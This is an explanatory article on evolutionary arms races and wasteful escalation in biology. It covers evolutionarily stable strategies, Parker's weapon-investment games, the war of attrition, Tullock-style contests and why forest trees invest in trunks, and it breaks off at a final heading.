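# Evolutionary arms races and wasteful escalation in biology

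## How natural selection can favour waste

Forest trees use a substantial part of their energy to grow trunks, and a trunk does little for a tree except hold its leaves above its neighbours' leaves. If every tree were shorter, each would catch about as much light as it does now and would have more energy left for seeds. But a tree that stayed short while its neighbours grew would stand in their shade. So all the trees grow tall, which leaves each of them less energy for seeds. Biologists find the same pattern in the weapons of male animals, in the speed of predators and prey, and in poisons and the resistance that evolves against them. Much of it comes from evolutionary arms races, in which each side's adaptations select for further adaptations in the other.

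In *The Solar Economy*, an extract from his 2009 book, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins compares the forest canopy to a meadow on stilts. It gathers sunlight at much the same rate as a prairie would, but uses far more resources to do so. He then imagines a "Forest of Friendship" in which all the trees somehow stop at 10 feet. If one mutant tree grows to 11 feet, the extra light more than makes up for the resources used to grow the extra foot of trunk, and its descendants spread. Once every tree is 11 feet tall, they all have to grow the extra foot but none gets more light from it, and a 12-foot mutant now has the advantage. Trees stop getting taller at the height where another foot would take more resources than the added light is worth to an individual tree. The forest's total output does not affect that height.

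### Relative fitness and stable strategies

Selection acts on relative fitness, an organism's reproductive success compared with that of its competitors. As a hypothetical example of why the comparison matters, suppose two neighbouring trees share enough light to make 20 seeds, and growing a tall trunk uses resources that would have made 4 seeds. Two short trees make 10 seeds each. If only one is tall, it captures enough light for 16 seeds and makes 12 after growing its trunk, while the short one makes 4. If both are tall, they split the light evenly and make 6 each.

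In a forest where every tree is short, a tall mutant has 1.2 times the reproductive success of the trees around it, so tallness spreads. Once every tree is tall, each makes 40 per cent fewer seeds than it would in the short forest, yet its relative fitness is 1, the same as when every tree was short. A loss that all the trees share equally gives no variant an advantage, so it does not slow the spread of the trait that caused it.

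The fitness of being tall therefore depends on how tall the neighbours are. Most models of evolution assign a fitness to each kind of individual and then calculate how the numbers of each kind change. Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that this approach fails when a genotype's fitness depends on which other genotypes are present and how common they are. Biologists call this kind of selection frequency-dependent.

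The method for analysing such waste came from a study of why animals hold back in fights. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and why mule deer bucks don't attack when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The accepted answer was that deadly fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted this, because selection between whole groups is likely to be effective only in rather special circumstances, and they looked for an explanation based on individual advantage. They used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists who study people struggle to measure money and injury on one scale, but for animals every outcome can be measured by its contribution to reproduction.

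Their central concept was the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once common, cannot be invaded by any rare alternative. Write E(J, I) for the expected payoff to an individual that plays strategy J against an opponent that plays I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that I does better against I than J does; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the two do equally well against I, but I does better against J than J does against itself.

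The reason for the tie-break is easiest to see in a mixed population. Suppose a fraction p plays I and the rest play J, and individuals meet at random. Their average payoffs are:

fitness of I = p·E(I, I) + (1 − p)·E(I, J)

fitness of J = p·E(J, I) + (1 − p)·E(J, J)

When J is a rare mutant, p is close to 1, so the fitness comparison depends almost entirely on the terms on the left. If those are equal, selection does not hold J back, and its numbers can drift upward by chance until J-players meet each other often enough for the terms on the right to matter. In the made-up forest, tall is an ESS because a tall tree among tall trees makes 6 seeds and a short one there makes 4. Short is not an ESS, because among short trees a tall tree makes 12 seeds and a short one makes 10.

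Ties occurred when Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between five fighting strategies. One was "Retaliator", which fights by convention unless its opponent turns dangerous, and another was "Mouse", which never fights dangerously. When these two meet each other or their own kind, neither side starts a dangerous fight, and the payoff is always 29.0 points. Maynard Smith and Price counted Retaliator as an ESS because no other strategy does better against it. It fails their strict definition, though, because Mouse does as well as Retaliator against both Retaliator and Mouse. Mouse can therefore spread by chance, unopposed by selection, and once it makes up more than 7 per cent of the population, a strategy that probes its opponents with occasional dangerous attacks becomes the most common type.

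Some games have several ESSs, and a population ends up at one or another depending on where it started. John Haigh's appendix to Maynard Smith's paper shows that a game with two pure strategies always has an ESS, while some games with three have none. A simulated population playing one of the games with no ESS cycled without settling.

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is not necessarily good for the population, nor is it necessarily wasteful. In the 1973 simulation, the all-out fighting strategy, "Hawk", lost to the restrained ones. The same reasoning explains why forest trees put so much energy into their trunks and why some snakes fight rivals without biting them. Whether a given rivalry is wasteful at its ESS depends on the payoffs.

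### The tragedy of the commons

The waste at an ESS is usually measured against the group optimum, the level of investment that would give the highest reproduction if every member of the population adopted it. Waste is reproduction at the group optimum minus reproduction at the ESS. In the made-up forest, every tree is short and produces 10 seeds at the group optimum, but each produces 6 at the ESS, so the waste is 4 seeds per tree.

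Biologists often describe this gap as a tragedy of the commons, the loss that follows when individuals overinvest in taking a shared resource. The phrase comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of herders on a common pasture. A herder who adds a cow gets all the benefit of that cow, but everyone who uses the pasture shares the loss of the grass it eats. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture fails.

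The forest does not quite fit this story, since trees do not use up the sun. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, address this by broadening the idea of what competitors destroy. It can be a physical resource like the pasture, or it can be the benefit that would exist if everybody held back, which plants competing for light destroy by growing tall. They give a similar example in bacteria, some of which make bacteriocins, toxins that kill other members of their species and also the cell that releases them. The producer's clonemates are immune and gain from their rivals' deaths, but the population as a whole would grow better if no cell made the toxin.

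Competition leads to a tragedy of the commons when the means of gaining a larger share reduce the group's total output. If one plant shades out another but makes as many seeds as the two would have made together without competing, the group loses nothing. *Demography and the tragedy of the commons* (Frank 2010) splits individual success into the share of local resources an individual takes from its neighbours and the value of that share, which depends on how productive the group is. Growing a trunk can increase a plant's share of the light, but it reduces the total because the sugar used to make wood is no longer available for seeds.

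The loss is harder to measure than to define. Rankin and colleagues endorse the proposal to define the size of a tragedy as the shortfall from a group whose members all share the same interests, but they acknowledge that zero selfishness can be defined in many ways. For most wild species, the group optimum has to be estimated from a model, so any figure for waste is only as reliable as that model.

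### What counts as an arms race

The tall mutant and its neighbours respond to one another over generations, and this reciprocal response is the core of an arms race. Dawkins traces the phrase to the biologist Hugh Cott, who wrote in 1940 of an "armament race" between hunters and hunted. The standard treatment is Dawkins and Krebs's 1979 paper, *Arms races between and within species*. It describes how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be a runaway escalation. For cheetahs and gazelles, the arms race is the slow improvement of both species' legs and lungs over evolutionary time, as distinct from any single chase.

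Richard Dawkins and John Krebs classified arms races in two independent ways. A race can run between species or within one, and it can be symmetric, where both sides get better at the same thing, or asymmetric, where one side attacks and the other defends.

| | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Between species | Different species of forest tree competing for a place in the canopy | Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks |
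| Within a species | Males competing with other males for mates | Queen ants and worker ants in conflict over the brood |

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts have become good at spotting a foreign egg but are remarkably bad at spotting a foreign chick. Dawkins and Krebs thought the idea of an arms race made this less mysterious. Wadhawan (2013), summarising their paper in *101. Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle*, recounts that they compared the host to a heroin addict, who may know that the drug is killing him and still be unable to stop. On this view, cuckoo eggs evolved to mimic the host's, and cuckoo chicks evolved a begging signal too strong for hosts to resist. Unequal stakes also help the cuckoo, because a cuckoo that fails to fool its host leaves no offspring, while a host that is fooled may still breed again. This is related to the life–dinner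 principle, the claim that prey evolve ahead of predators because they have more to lose.

Ants are a stranger case because the two sides, queen and workers, share a gene pool. In a colony with one queen who mated once, the workers are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers, while the queen is equally related to her daughters and sons. Workers therefore benefit from a higher proportion of females in the brood than the queen does. In *Evolutionary Conflict*, Queller and Strassmann (2018) describe how the queen produces surplus males and the workers kill them. But a female larva can become either a queen or a worker depending on how the colony feeds it, so the same females carry genes that help queens and genes that help workers. This makes it hard to say what winning would mean for either side.

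Rivalry between males is the case closest to ordinary Darwinian competition. Dawkins and Krebs suggested that it may explain why lineages tend to evolve larger bodies (Cope's rule), and even why some lineages go extinct.

Dawkins and Krebs expected little escalation from symmetric races between species, because competing species tend to diverge instead. Thirty years later, Dawkins used forest trees as his example of just such a race. The two positions are compatible if species diverge only when they have another resource to turn to. Two finch species can specialise on different seeds, but light comes from above, so a plant that doesn't compete for height has to live on the light left underneath. Some plants do this, and Queller and Strassmann list shade tolerance as the counter-strategy to growing tall.

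Those two authors also define an arms race more strictly, as an increased rate of reciprocal adaptive evolution in two conflicting parties, caused specifically by their conflict. The parties must be pushing some shared outcome in opposite directions. A line of fast cheetahs that gradually replaces a line of slow ones does not qualify unless the cheetahs are racing for the same prey. This definition requires more evidence, since a big weapon and a thick shell do not by themselves show that either one evolved faster because of the other.

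Even "runaway" escalation comes to an end. Dawkins and Krebs describe several possible outcomes: one lineage may drive the other extinct, one may reach its optimum and prevent the other from reaching its own, both may settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees have, or the race may cycle indefinitely.

### Spending the prize and spending the budget

It is easy to confuse dissipation with total commitment when discussing how far such a race goes. Dissipation is the share of a prize's value that competitors use up in contesting it. Total commitment is an outcome in which an organism puts nearly all of its disposable budget, or its life, into rivalry. A contest can use up the prize's whole value and still take only a small part of an organism's budget.

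Maynard Smith modelled contests in which neither animal can injure the other and the one that displays longer wins. At the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), the animals spend on average as much on a contest as they win from it. When they compete for a piece of food, he argued, the winner's advantage over the loser is only the energy the loser must spend finding another like it, which may be a small fraction of the energy in the food. If the prize were instead all the energy in the food, a stable population would burn everything it ate and could not survive.

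One of his own examples, with numbers added, illustrates this. Two birds compete for a territory that has room for one. The winner can expect to raise 10 chicks over its life, while the loser moves to a somewhat poorer habitat and can expect 9, so the prize is worth 1 chick. At the ESS, each bird loses half a chick on average through delayed breeding and energy spent on display, and their combined loss equals the full value of the prize. With even odds of winning, each bird averages 9 chicks, the same as if the good territory did not exist. If the birds had settled the matter at once by some arbitrary rule, they would have averaged 9.5, so the contest reduces their expected reproduction by only about 5 per cent.

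Animals can also commit totally to a fight while dissipating little of the prize's value. Suppose two ageing males can each expect one more offspring if they walk away, and the winner of a fight will father 20. If each puts everything he has left into the fight, together they give up 2 expected offspring for a prize of 20, a dissipation of 10 per cent. A prize pushes an animal toward total commitment when it is large compared with what the animal could still achieve by staying out.

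Most organisms can usually gain a good deal by staying out of arms races. Dawkins describes a gazelle that puts more than the optimal amount into running. It may escape predators, but it builds the extra muscle and bone with food it could have used to produce young. A rival that puts slightly less into speed runs a slightly higher risk of being eaten but leaves more descendants.

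## The arithmetic of contests

A stag grows his antlers before the autumn rut, so the fitness he loses by growing them does not depend on which rivals he meets or whether he wins. Geoffrey Parker analysed contests of this kind in *Arms races in evolution* (1983), using a model he called the opponent-independent costs game. Two animals dispute a resource, and the bigger, better-armed one takes it. Fighting itself reduces fitness very little. Investing in arms reduces it by an amount that depends only on the animal's own investment. A strategy in this game is a level of investment in arms.

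### Paying for arms in advance

Suppose the prize is worth V and an investment of x reduces an animal's fitness by x. No single level of investment is stable. If every animal invests V/4, every contest is a tie, so each animal wins half the time and gains V/2 − V/4 = V/4 on average. A mutant that invests slightly more wins every contest and gains almost 3V/4. Its descendants spread until a slightly better-armed mutant beats them. Once the usual investment passes V/2, the average animal loses fitness by competing, and an unarmed animal does better because it neither gains nor loses fitness.

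There is an equilibrium if investments vary at random. Suppose a rival's investment is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and V. An animal that invests x then beats it with probability x/V, so the expected gain is:

V·(x/V) − x = 0

Against a rival that picks its investment at random between 0 and V, every investment in that range does equally well on average. Investing more than V guarantees a win but exceeds the value of the prize. An animal therefore cannot do better than to pick at random in the same way. When both do so, each invests V/2 on average and wins half its contests, so its expected net gain is zero. Together they invest an average of V, so dissipation of the prize's value is complete.

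This equilibrium is not an ESS, because it fails the tie-break in the definition. Call the random strategy I, and let J be a mutant that always invests some fixed amount m between 0 and V. Both gain zero against I, so what matters is how each does against J. The random strategy beats J with probability 1 − m/V and spends V/2 on average. Two J-players tie, and each spends m. So:

E(I, J) = V·(1 − m/V) − V/2 = V/2 − m

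E(J, J) = V/2 − m

The two are equal, so selection does not push J back down when it becomes more common. The same is true of any mixture of investments between 0 and V. If investments near V/4 become more common by chance, animals that invest just over V/4 win more often and increase, which then favours animals that invest slightly more. The population circles the equilibrium without returning to it. An ESS has to be an equilibrium in which both animals play the same strategy, and the two-animal game has no other equilibrium of this kind, so it has no ESS. Gardiner (2016), in *The behaviour of strategy-frequencies in Parker's model*, credits this result to a 1978 paper by Rose, which allowed animals to invest any amount.

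### Random variation in arms

The result depends on an animal getting exactly the arms it invests in, but real antlers also depend on food, disease and luck. In Parker's 1983 version, a strategy sets the investment exactly, and the resulting arms vary at random around an average that rises with investment. A tiny extra investment then makes winning only slightly more likely, instead of turning a tie into a certain win, so there can be a point where further investment does more harm than good.

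Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 1, and investing x in arms costs x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each animal's arms differ from its investment by a random amount, equally likely to be any value between −a and a. If both animals invest the same amount x, a small extra investment d by one of them raises its chance of winning by d/(2a) and costs it about x·d. The gain and the cost balance when x = 1/(2a).

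With a = 1, each animal invests 0.5, loses 0.125 by doing so, and has a net gain of 0.375. An unarmed mutant would win 28 per cent of its contests by luck, for a gain of 0.28, so it could not spread. Investing 0.5 is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), and the two animals together use up only a quarter of the prize.

If the random variation is half as large (a = 0.5), the balance point rises to an investment of 1, which costs each animal half the prize and leaves it no net gain. With even less variation, the balance point costs more than half the prize, so an unarmed mutant does better than the rest of the population and no single level of investment is stable. More generally, Parker found that the ESS depends on how chance distributes the arms and how steeply costs rise, and that some combinations have no ESS.

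John Maynard Smith and Brown reached similar conclusions about growth in *Competition and body size* (1986). If fitness depends on being larger than one's competitors, body size can escalate without settling. In asexual populations it may go through cycles, in which large animals come to need so many resources to grow that small mutants can take over despite losing contests, and size then begins to increase again. In sexual species with two sets of chromosomes, an irreversible increase in size is more likely. Their model has no stable state in which all animals are nearly the same size, but enough environmental variation can produce a stable spread of sizes, even if the animals do not differ genetically.

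Researchers disagree about how often real populations are at an ESS. In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) cite Parker's work in arguing that conflict can keep behaviour changing almost continuously. They simulated a signaller that benefits when a second animal works harder than is good for it. When the signaller had only one possible appearance, the population settled at the expected equilibrium. With two or more, new appearances kept replacing old ones, and the second animal usually worked too hard. The simulation models manipulation, so it is of little use for predicting antler size, but it shows that a stable outcome can depend on the modeller allowing few options.

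### Paying until one side quits

In the display contests that Maynard Smith analysed, both animals spend time and energy until one gives up, and the winner then stops too. Biologists call this the war of attrition. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, contrasts it with games about weapons, in which the winner recovers none of its investment. Economists treat both as auctions in which the losers also pay. Metzger (2011), in *Invader Strategies in the War of Attrition with Private Information*, explains that in one type, which corresponds to Parker's game, every bidder pays its own bid, while in the war of attrition the winner pays only the loser's bid.

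An animal's strategy here is the most time and energy it will use before leaving. No fixed limit can be stable, because a mutant with a slightly higher limit beats it. The stable strategy must therefore set the limit at random, with probabilities that make every limit equally good on average. Otherwise animals that used the better limits would become more common.

The right distribution follows from what an animal gains by staying a little longer. Suppose both animals have already spent m. Staying a short while more costs a further d, and it wins the prize if the rival leaves in that time. Let h be the rival's rate of leaving per unit of cost, so that the chance it leaves during this interval is h·d. Staying is worth exactly as much as leaving when:

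V·h·d = d, so h = 1/V

The cost already spent does not appear in this equation, because the animal has lost it whether it stays or goes. So the rate of leaving is the same throughout the contest. If S(m) is the probability that an animal is willing to spend at least m, S falls at a rate of S/V from a starting value of 1, which gives:

S(m) = e^(−m/V)

Persistence therefore follows an exponential distribution with an average of V. About half of all animals would leave before spending 0.7V, while 5 per cent would hold out until they had spent 3V, three times what they could win. Long waits are not mistakes, because at every moment the expected gain from waiting a little longer equals what the animal would spend by doing so.

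Each of two such animals leaves at a rate of 1/V, so the contest ends at a rate of 2/V and lasts until each has spent V/2 on average. The animals win half their contests and gain V/2 from them, so their expected net gain is again zero. This is as wasteful as Parker's game with exact arms. The difference is that Maynard Smith proved the exponential strategy to be an ESS. Against a mutant J that always stays until the cost reaches m, the payoffs are:

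E(I, J) = 2V·e^(−m/V) − V

E(J, J) = V/2 − m

Against a J-player, which always persists to cost m, an exponential player has a higher expected payoff than another J-player would, whatever the value of m. The difference is smallest when m is about 0.7V, where it is 0.19V (V is the value of the prize). Two J-players always run the contest to its full cost, whereas an exponential player that meets J often leaves early and saves part of that cost. In Parker's game, an animal cannot save anything by giving way, because it has already borne the cost of its arms.

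Maynard Smith drew two predictions from the model. Contests should vary greatly in length, and an animal should display at the same intensity whether or not it is about to leave, because a rival that could see it weakening would wait. He found support for both in a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied widely in length and winners and losers behaved alike until near the end. The model assumes that each animal sets its limit beforehand, but Geritz points out that a real animal may decide to stay when it sees its opponent getting tired.

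The waste disappears if the animals can tell their roles apart. Suppose the first to arrive at a territory is always prepared to spend more than V, and the latecomer always leaves at once. A latecomer that tried to outlast the owner would spend more than the prize is worth, so the rule is an ESS. Neither animal spends anything, and animals that arrive first half the time gain V/2 per contest on average. The rule works even if arriving first does not make an animal better at fighting. As evidence, Maynard Smith described an experiment by Kummer on hamadryas baboons, in which a male watched another male form a bond with a female and then avoided conflict with him when released into the enclosure. When Kummer reversed the two males' roles with a different female, the male that had given way kept the female. The opposite rule, under which owners leave and latecomers stay, is also an ESS in the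 model, so the theory explains why a convention can last but not why animals follow this one.

When animals differ in ways that only they themselves can perceive, such as how hungry they are, each can have a fixed limit that rises with how much it values the prize. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an animal that values the prize at v should be prepared to spend −ln(1 − v) − v. This is 0.19 when v is 0.5 and 1.40 when v is 0.9. Contests still vary in length, but now because hunger varies. When the range of values becomes very narrow, the limits follow the exponential distribution again.

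Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith showed that this rule is an ESS, but Metzger argues that it is less secure than their result suggests. If a small group that values the prize differently joins the population, the best rule changes slightly for everyone while most animals still follow the old one. For some values of the prize, the new rule may do worse than the old one, so selection does not reliably move the whole population to it. The exponential strategy for equal values passes this stricter test.

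### How much of a budget goes into rivalry

In both games, an animal's investment is measured against the prize. To show how close the animal comes to total commitment, a model must also include its total resources. Parker considered two kinds of fitness. In the additive kind, the fitness lost by growing arms is subtracted from the benefit of winning. In the multiplicative kind, the benefit is multiplied by the chance of surviving with those arms. He thought the second was likely to suit males that fight over females, since a male that dies before the rut gains nothing from his weapons.

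As an illustration of the multiplicative kind, give each male a budget of 1. He puts a share x into weapons and survives with probability 1 − x. He competes against n − 1 unrelated rivals, each of whom invests y, and his chance of winning is:

p = x^r / (x^r + (n − 1)·y^r)

In what economists call the Tullock function, a male's chance of winning is proportional to the size of his weapons raised to the power r, known as decisiveness. With r = 1, a male whose weapons are twice as large as a rival's has twice the rival's chance of winning. With r = 4, he has 16 times the chance. With r = 0, weapons make no difference.

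His fitness is p·(1 − x). At the best value of x, a small further investment raises his chance of winning by the same proportion as it lowers his chance of surviving. The proportional rise in p per unit of investment is (r/x)·(1 − p), and the proportional fall in survival is 1/(1 − x), so:

(r/x)·(1 − p) = 1/(1 − x)

In a population where every male invests the same, x = y and p = 1/n. Putting this in and solving for x gives:

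x = r(n − 1) / (n + r(n − 1))

For a male whose rivals all invest this amount, the left side of the balance equation falls as he invests more and the right side rises. The two sides are equal at only one investment, and any other does worse, so the solution is an ESS for every positive value of r. An unarmed mutant could invade in the additive game with little random variation, but here an unarmed male never wins and so has no offspring.

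With two males and r = 1, the formula gives each male's spending on weapons as 1/(2 + 1), or 0.33 of his budget. With ten males, the share is 9/(10 + 9), or 0.47. If r rises to 4, the share for ten males becomes 36/(10 + 36), or 0.78.

| Share of budget committed | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 20 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 males | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 10 males | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
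| Unlimited number of males | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

However many rivals there are, the share of his budget that each male commits stays below r/(1 + r), which is a half when r = 1. The share approaches 1 only as r grows without limit. For ten males to commit 99 per cent of their budgets, r would have to be 110, and a weapon 1 per cent larger than a rival's would then triple a male's odds against him.

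When fitness is additive, more rivals have the opposite effect. Chatterjee, Reiter and Nowak (2012), in *Evolutionary dynamics of biological auctions*, found that the average bid falls as the number of participants rises, both in contests where each animal loses what it bid and in wars of attrition, because each participant is less likely to win and so more likely to waste a high bid. When fitness is multiplicative, a male who is less likely to win also has less to lose by dying. His survival is valuable only because of the matings he might win, so a male with a 1 in 10 chance gives up less by risking his life than one with a 1 in 2 chance.

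The share committed is also the share of fitness lost. If all the males cut their weapons to almost nothing, each would still win one time in n and nearly all would survive. Whether the males' investment reduces the number of young depends on the females. Fromhage and Kokko (2014), in *Sexually selected traits evolve positive allometry when some matings occur*, simulated males with the same trade-off between weapons and survival and the same Tullock function. Each female in their simulation has four offspring however much the males have invested, so the weapons shorten males' lives without reducing the size of the next generation.

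### Parker's predictions

Parker predicted that males should invest more, and take a greater risk of dying, when fewer of them hold the available females. Species with larger harems should therefore have males that are larger relative to females and have heavier weapons, which biologists can check by comparing species. The formula gives the same prediction if n is the number of males per successful male, but it also suggests that the effect should level off. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Life history strategies and the size game*, modelled a contest over size with red deer in mind. Red deer stags hold up to 15 hinds. With r = 1, raising n from 2 to 10 increases the share committed from 0.33 to 0.47, but raising it from 10 to 15 increases the share only to 0.48.

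Parker also predicted the highest investment where most individuals are small and poorly armed, as is common in species that keep growing throughout life. The example with random variation suggests a reason. A little extra investment changes the result only when two animals would otherwise have been almost equally armed, and this happens more often when most animals are similarly small. With the same standard deviation, two animals drawn from an exponential distribution, which has many small animals and a few large ones, are nearly equal about 1.8 times as often as two drawn from a bell curve, so the reward for slightly larger weapons is also about 1.8 times as high.

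The model can also cover contests between two kinds of opponent, such as predators and prey or parents and offspring. Parker expected the ESS in these cases to be a pair of arms levels, one for each side.

### Matings that weapons do not decide

The formula assumes that weapons decide every mating, but a male without antlers may come across a female that no other male is guarding. Suppose a share q of matings go to males at random. If every male invests x, only a fraction 1 − x survive to mate. An unarmed mutant is sure to survive, and his relative reproductive success is at least q, compared with 1 − x for the armed males. He does better than they do if q is greater than 1 − x, so a population in which every male invests x can be stable only if x is no more than 1 − q.

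With ten males and r = 4, the balance point is 0.76 when 10 per cent of matings are random. An armed male's success is then 0.24 and an unarmed mutant's is 0.10, so the population is stable. When 30 per cent of matings are random, the balance point falls to 0.72. An armed male's success is then 0.28 and an unarmed mutant's is 0.30, so no single level of investment is stable. Raising r does not remove this limit, because the more the armed males invest, the fewer random matings an unarmed male needs to do better than they do. Total commitment by every male therefore requires almost all matings to depend on weapons.

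Fromhage and Kokko found the same tendency in their simulations. Males evolved larger weapons or ornaments when uncontested matings were rare, when more males competed at a time, and when the trait was more decisive. Uncontested matings also affect large and small males differently. In a simple version of their model, a male with resources s and a baseline mating success of c even without the trait should invest a share (s − c)/(2s) of his resources in it. If c is 0, all males should invest half. If c is 0.2, a male with resources of 1 should invest 40% of them, while one with resources of 0.5 should invest only 30%, because he gives up proportionately more by risking the matings he would get anyway.

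## Why forest trees build trunks

A tree needs sugar to make the wood of its trunk, and more every year to keep the living part of the trunk alive. The amount of wood needed rises much faster than the tree's height, because a taller trunk must also be thicker or it will buckle. *A tree's quest for light* (Fransson, Brännström and Franklin, 2020) models how a single tree should grow beneath a closed canopy. In the model, the smallest diameter that keeps a tree from breaking is proportional to its height raised to the power 1.5. Trunk volume is proportional to height times the square of diameter, so the least wood that can hold a tree up rises with the fourth power of its height, and a tree twice as tall needs at least 16 times as much.

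Upkeep also rises with height. Water reaches the leaves through sapwood, the living outer part of the trunk. In the model, each kilogram of leaves needs a fixed cross-section of sapwood, so the tree has to keep more of it alive when the leaves are higher. With the values that Fransson and colleagues used, a tree with a 30-metre stem has 15 kg of living stem wood and 3 kg of thick roots for each kilogram of leaves. Before the tree grows at all, maintaining and replacing that wood takes about 0.54 kg of plant matter a year, or about 14 per cent of the 4 kg that a kilogram of leaves produces in full sunlight.

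In return, the tree gets light. Fransson and colleagues based the shape of their light profile on measurements in a rainforest, and tried canopies of several heights. At a young tree's starting height, between 23 and 40 per cent of the light above the canopy gets through. Light then increases with height, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near the top. Where it increases fastest, another metre of height adds between 7 and 36 per cent of full sunlight.

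The growth path that produced the most seeds over a lifetime had four stages. The tree widened its crown, then put its growth into its stem until it neared the canopy, then widened its crown again, and finally stopped growing and made seeds. A tree that always grew in whatever way benefited it most at its current light level could get permanently stuck in the shade.

### How much of a forest's production goes into wood

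Ecologists measure a forest's production as net primary production, the plant matter its plants make in a year from the sugar left after respiration. The Chilean figures below come from *The Oldest, Slowest Rainforests in the World?*, a study of two forests of alerce, a conifer. The Colombian figures come from *Net Primary Productivity and Edaphic Fertility in Two Pluvial Tropical Forests*. For cool-temperate forests, *Litterfall production and fine root dynamics in cool-temperate forests* gives the combined share of litter and fine roots, and the figures for wood are the remainder.

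| Forest | Share of net primary production that becomes wood |
|---|---|
| Alerce forest, Chilean coast | 24% |
| Alerce forest, Chilean Andes | 31% |
| Rainforest at Opogodó, Colombia | 33% |
| Rainforest at Pacurita, Colombia | 45% |
| Cool-temperate deciduous forests | 38% |
| Cool-temperate coniferous forests | 45% |

*Where does the carbon go?* reports that two temperate forests in the United States, Duke and Oak Ridge, put a larger share of their carbon into wood than into leaves, fine roots or reproduction.

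Trees are therefore far from putting nearly everything into their trunks. But the share that becomes wood differs from the share that goes into competition. Wood includes branches and thick roots, some of which a tree would need even without neighbours. The figures also leave out the sugar that keeps sapwood alive, and some growth in leaves and fine roots is competitive too.

Trees put far less growth into seeds than into wood. In the Colombian forests, new wood came to 7.8 tonnes per hectare a year at Opogodó and 10.9 at Pacurita, about 26 times the weight of the flowers, fruit and seeds in the litter (0.30 and 0.41 tonnes). The true ratio is probably lower, because animals eat some fruit and seeds before they fall. *Forest Age Rivals Climate to Explain Reproductive Allocation Patterns in Forest Ecosystems* combines 824 observations from 393 sites. It finds that the share of production going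 to reproduction is about 60 per cent higher in tropical forests than in boreal ones, and that a forest's age affects this share about as much as climate does.

### Games of height

The simplest height game has only one rule. If the neighbours' height is u and a tree needs to be taller by θ to get out of their shade, its best height is:

v = u + θ

Morris, Lundberg and Brown (2016), in *On strategies of plant behaviour*, point out that with this rule alone selection would favour taller trees without limit. A realistic model therefore mainly has to describe how many resources a tree uses for each extra metre and how much light it gains.

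Thomas Givnish built an early model of this kind for woodland herbs in *On the Adaptive Significance of Leaf Height in Forest Herbs* (1982). A herb that overtops its neighbours catches more light per gram of leaf, but it has to put more of its shoot into stem and less into leaves. At a given density, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is the height at which, if all the plants share it, neither a taller nor a shorter plant would grow faster. This height rises as the plants cover more of the ground, because a plant in a sparse patch has few neighbours to shade it. Givnish found that forest herbs fitted this prediction well.

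Iwasa, Cohen and Leon (1985), in *Tree height and crown shape, as results of competitive games*, applied the same approach to trees. In their model, each tree has the height that maximises its net production in the light its neighbours leave it. Competition is one-sided because higher leaves shade lower ones but not the reverse. When all the trees have the same height at equilibrium, that height is greater if the trees stand closer together or carry more leaves, and lower if wood requires more resources or the crowns are deep. Deep crowns reduce the height because a deep-crowned tree that grows slightly taller than its neighbours lifts only its top leaves out of their shade, whereas a tree with a thin, flat crown lifts nearly all of them.

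Iwasa and colleagues also worked out the best shape for a crown. A tree standing alone should have a half-sphere of leaves. As trees crowd together, the leaves should shift upward, although in the model some leaves still grow all the way down to the ground. Many forest trees have bare lower trunks, so the researchers had to look for other explanations.

### Richer sites and taller stands

Falster and Westoby (2003) reviewed 14 game-theoretic models of height in *Plant height and evolutionary games*. The models predict taller vegetation where the leaf area index, the leaf area above each square metre of ground, is higher. They also predict that plants should grow upward for a time before they put anything into reproduction, as in Fransson's model.

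Leaf area has this effect because more leaves cast deeper shade. If each layer of leaves lets through 60 per cent of the light that reaches it, a plant gets 36 per cent of full sunlight under two layers and less than 5 per cent under six. A site with more water and nutrients can support more layers, so a tree there loses more light if it falls behind its neighbours, and benefits more from growing another metre of trunk to keep up. Rich soil therefore makes trees grow more and also makes it worthwhile for them to put a larger share of that growth into their trunks.

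In *Competition alters predicted forest carbon cycle responses to nitrogen availability*, Weng, Dybzinski and colleagues used the same model in two ways to simulate forests at different levels of nitrogen supply. In some runs, every tree divided its growth between leaves, roots and wood by a fixed rule. In others, trees with different rules competed until the most successful one dominated. Total production rose with nitrogen by a similar amount in both. But as nitrogen increased, the share of growth going to wood rose in the competitive runs, at the expense of fine roots, and fell in the fixed-rule runs. Forest biomass therefore increased much more steeply with nitrogen when the trees competed.

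Field data support this only slightly. The global synthesis of reproduction found that forests on soils with more nitrogen put a slightly smaller share of their production into flowers, fruit and seeds. One would expect this if trees on rich soil put more into height, but the relationship is weak and does not show where the rest of the production went.

David King tested a height game more directly in *The Adaptive Significance of Tree Height* (1990) by comparing it with forest yield tables, which record how tall an even-aged stand becomes, and how much wood it produces, at each age on better and worse land. The tables suit this test because they describe whole stands, as the game does. However, foresters commonly grade land by the height its trees reach at a set age, so the tables can do little to confirm that better land has taller trees. A stronger test is whether the game predicts the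 height itself, using costs estimated independently of the heights.

### Farrior's two stands

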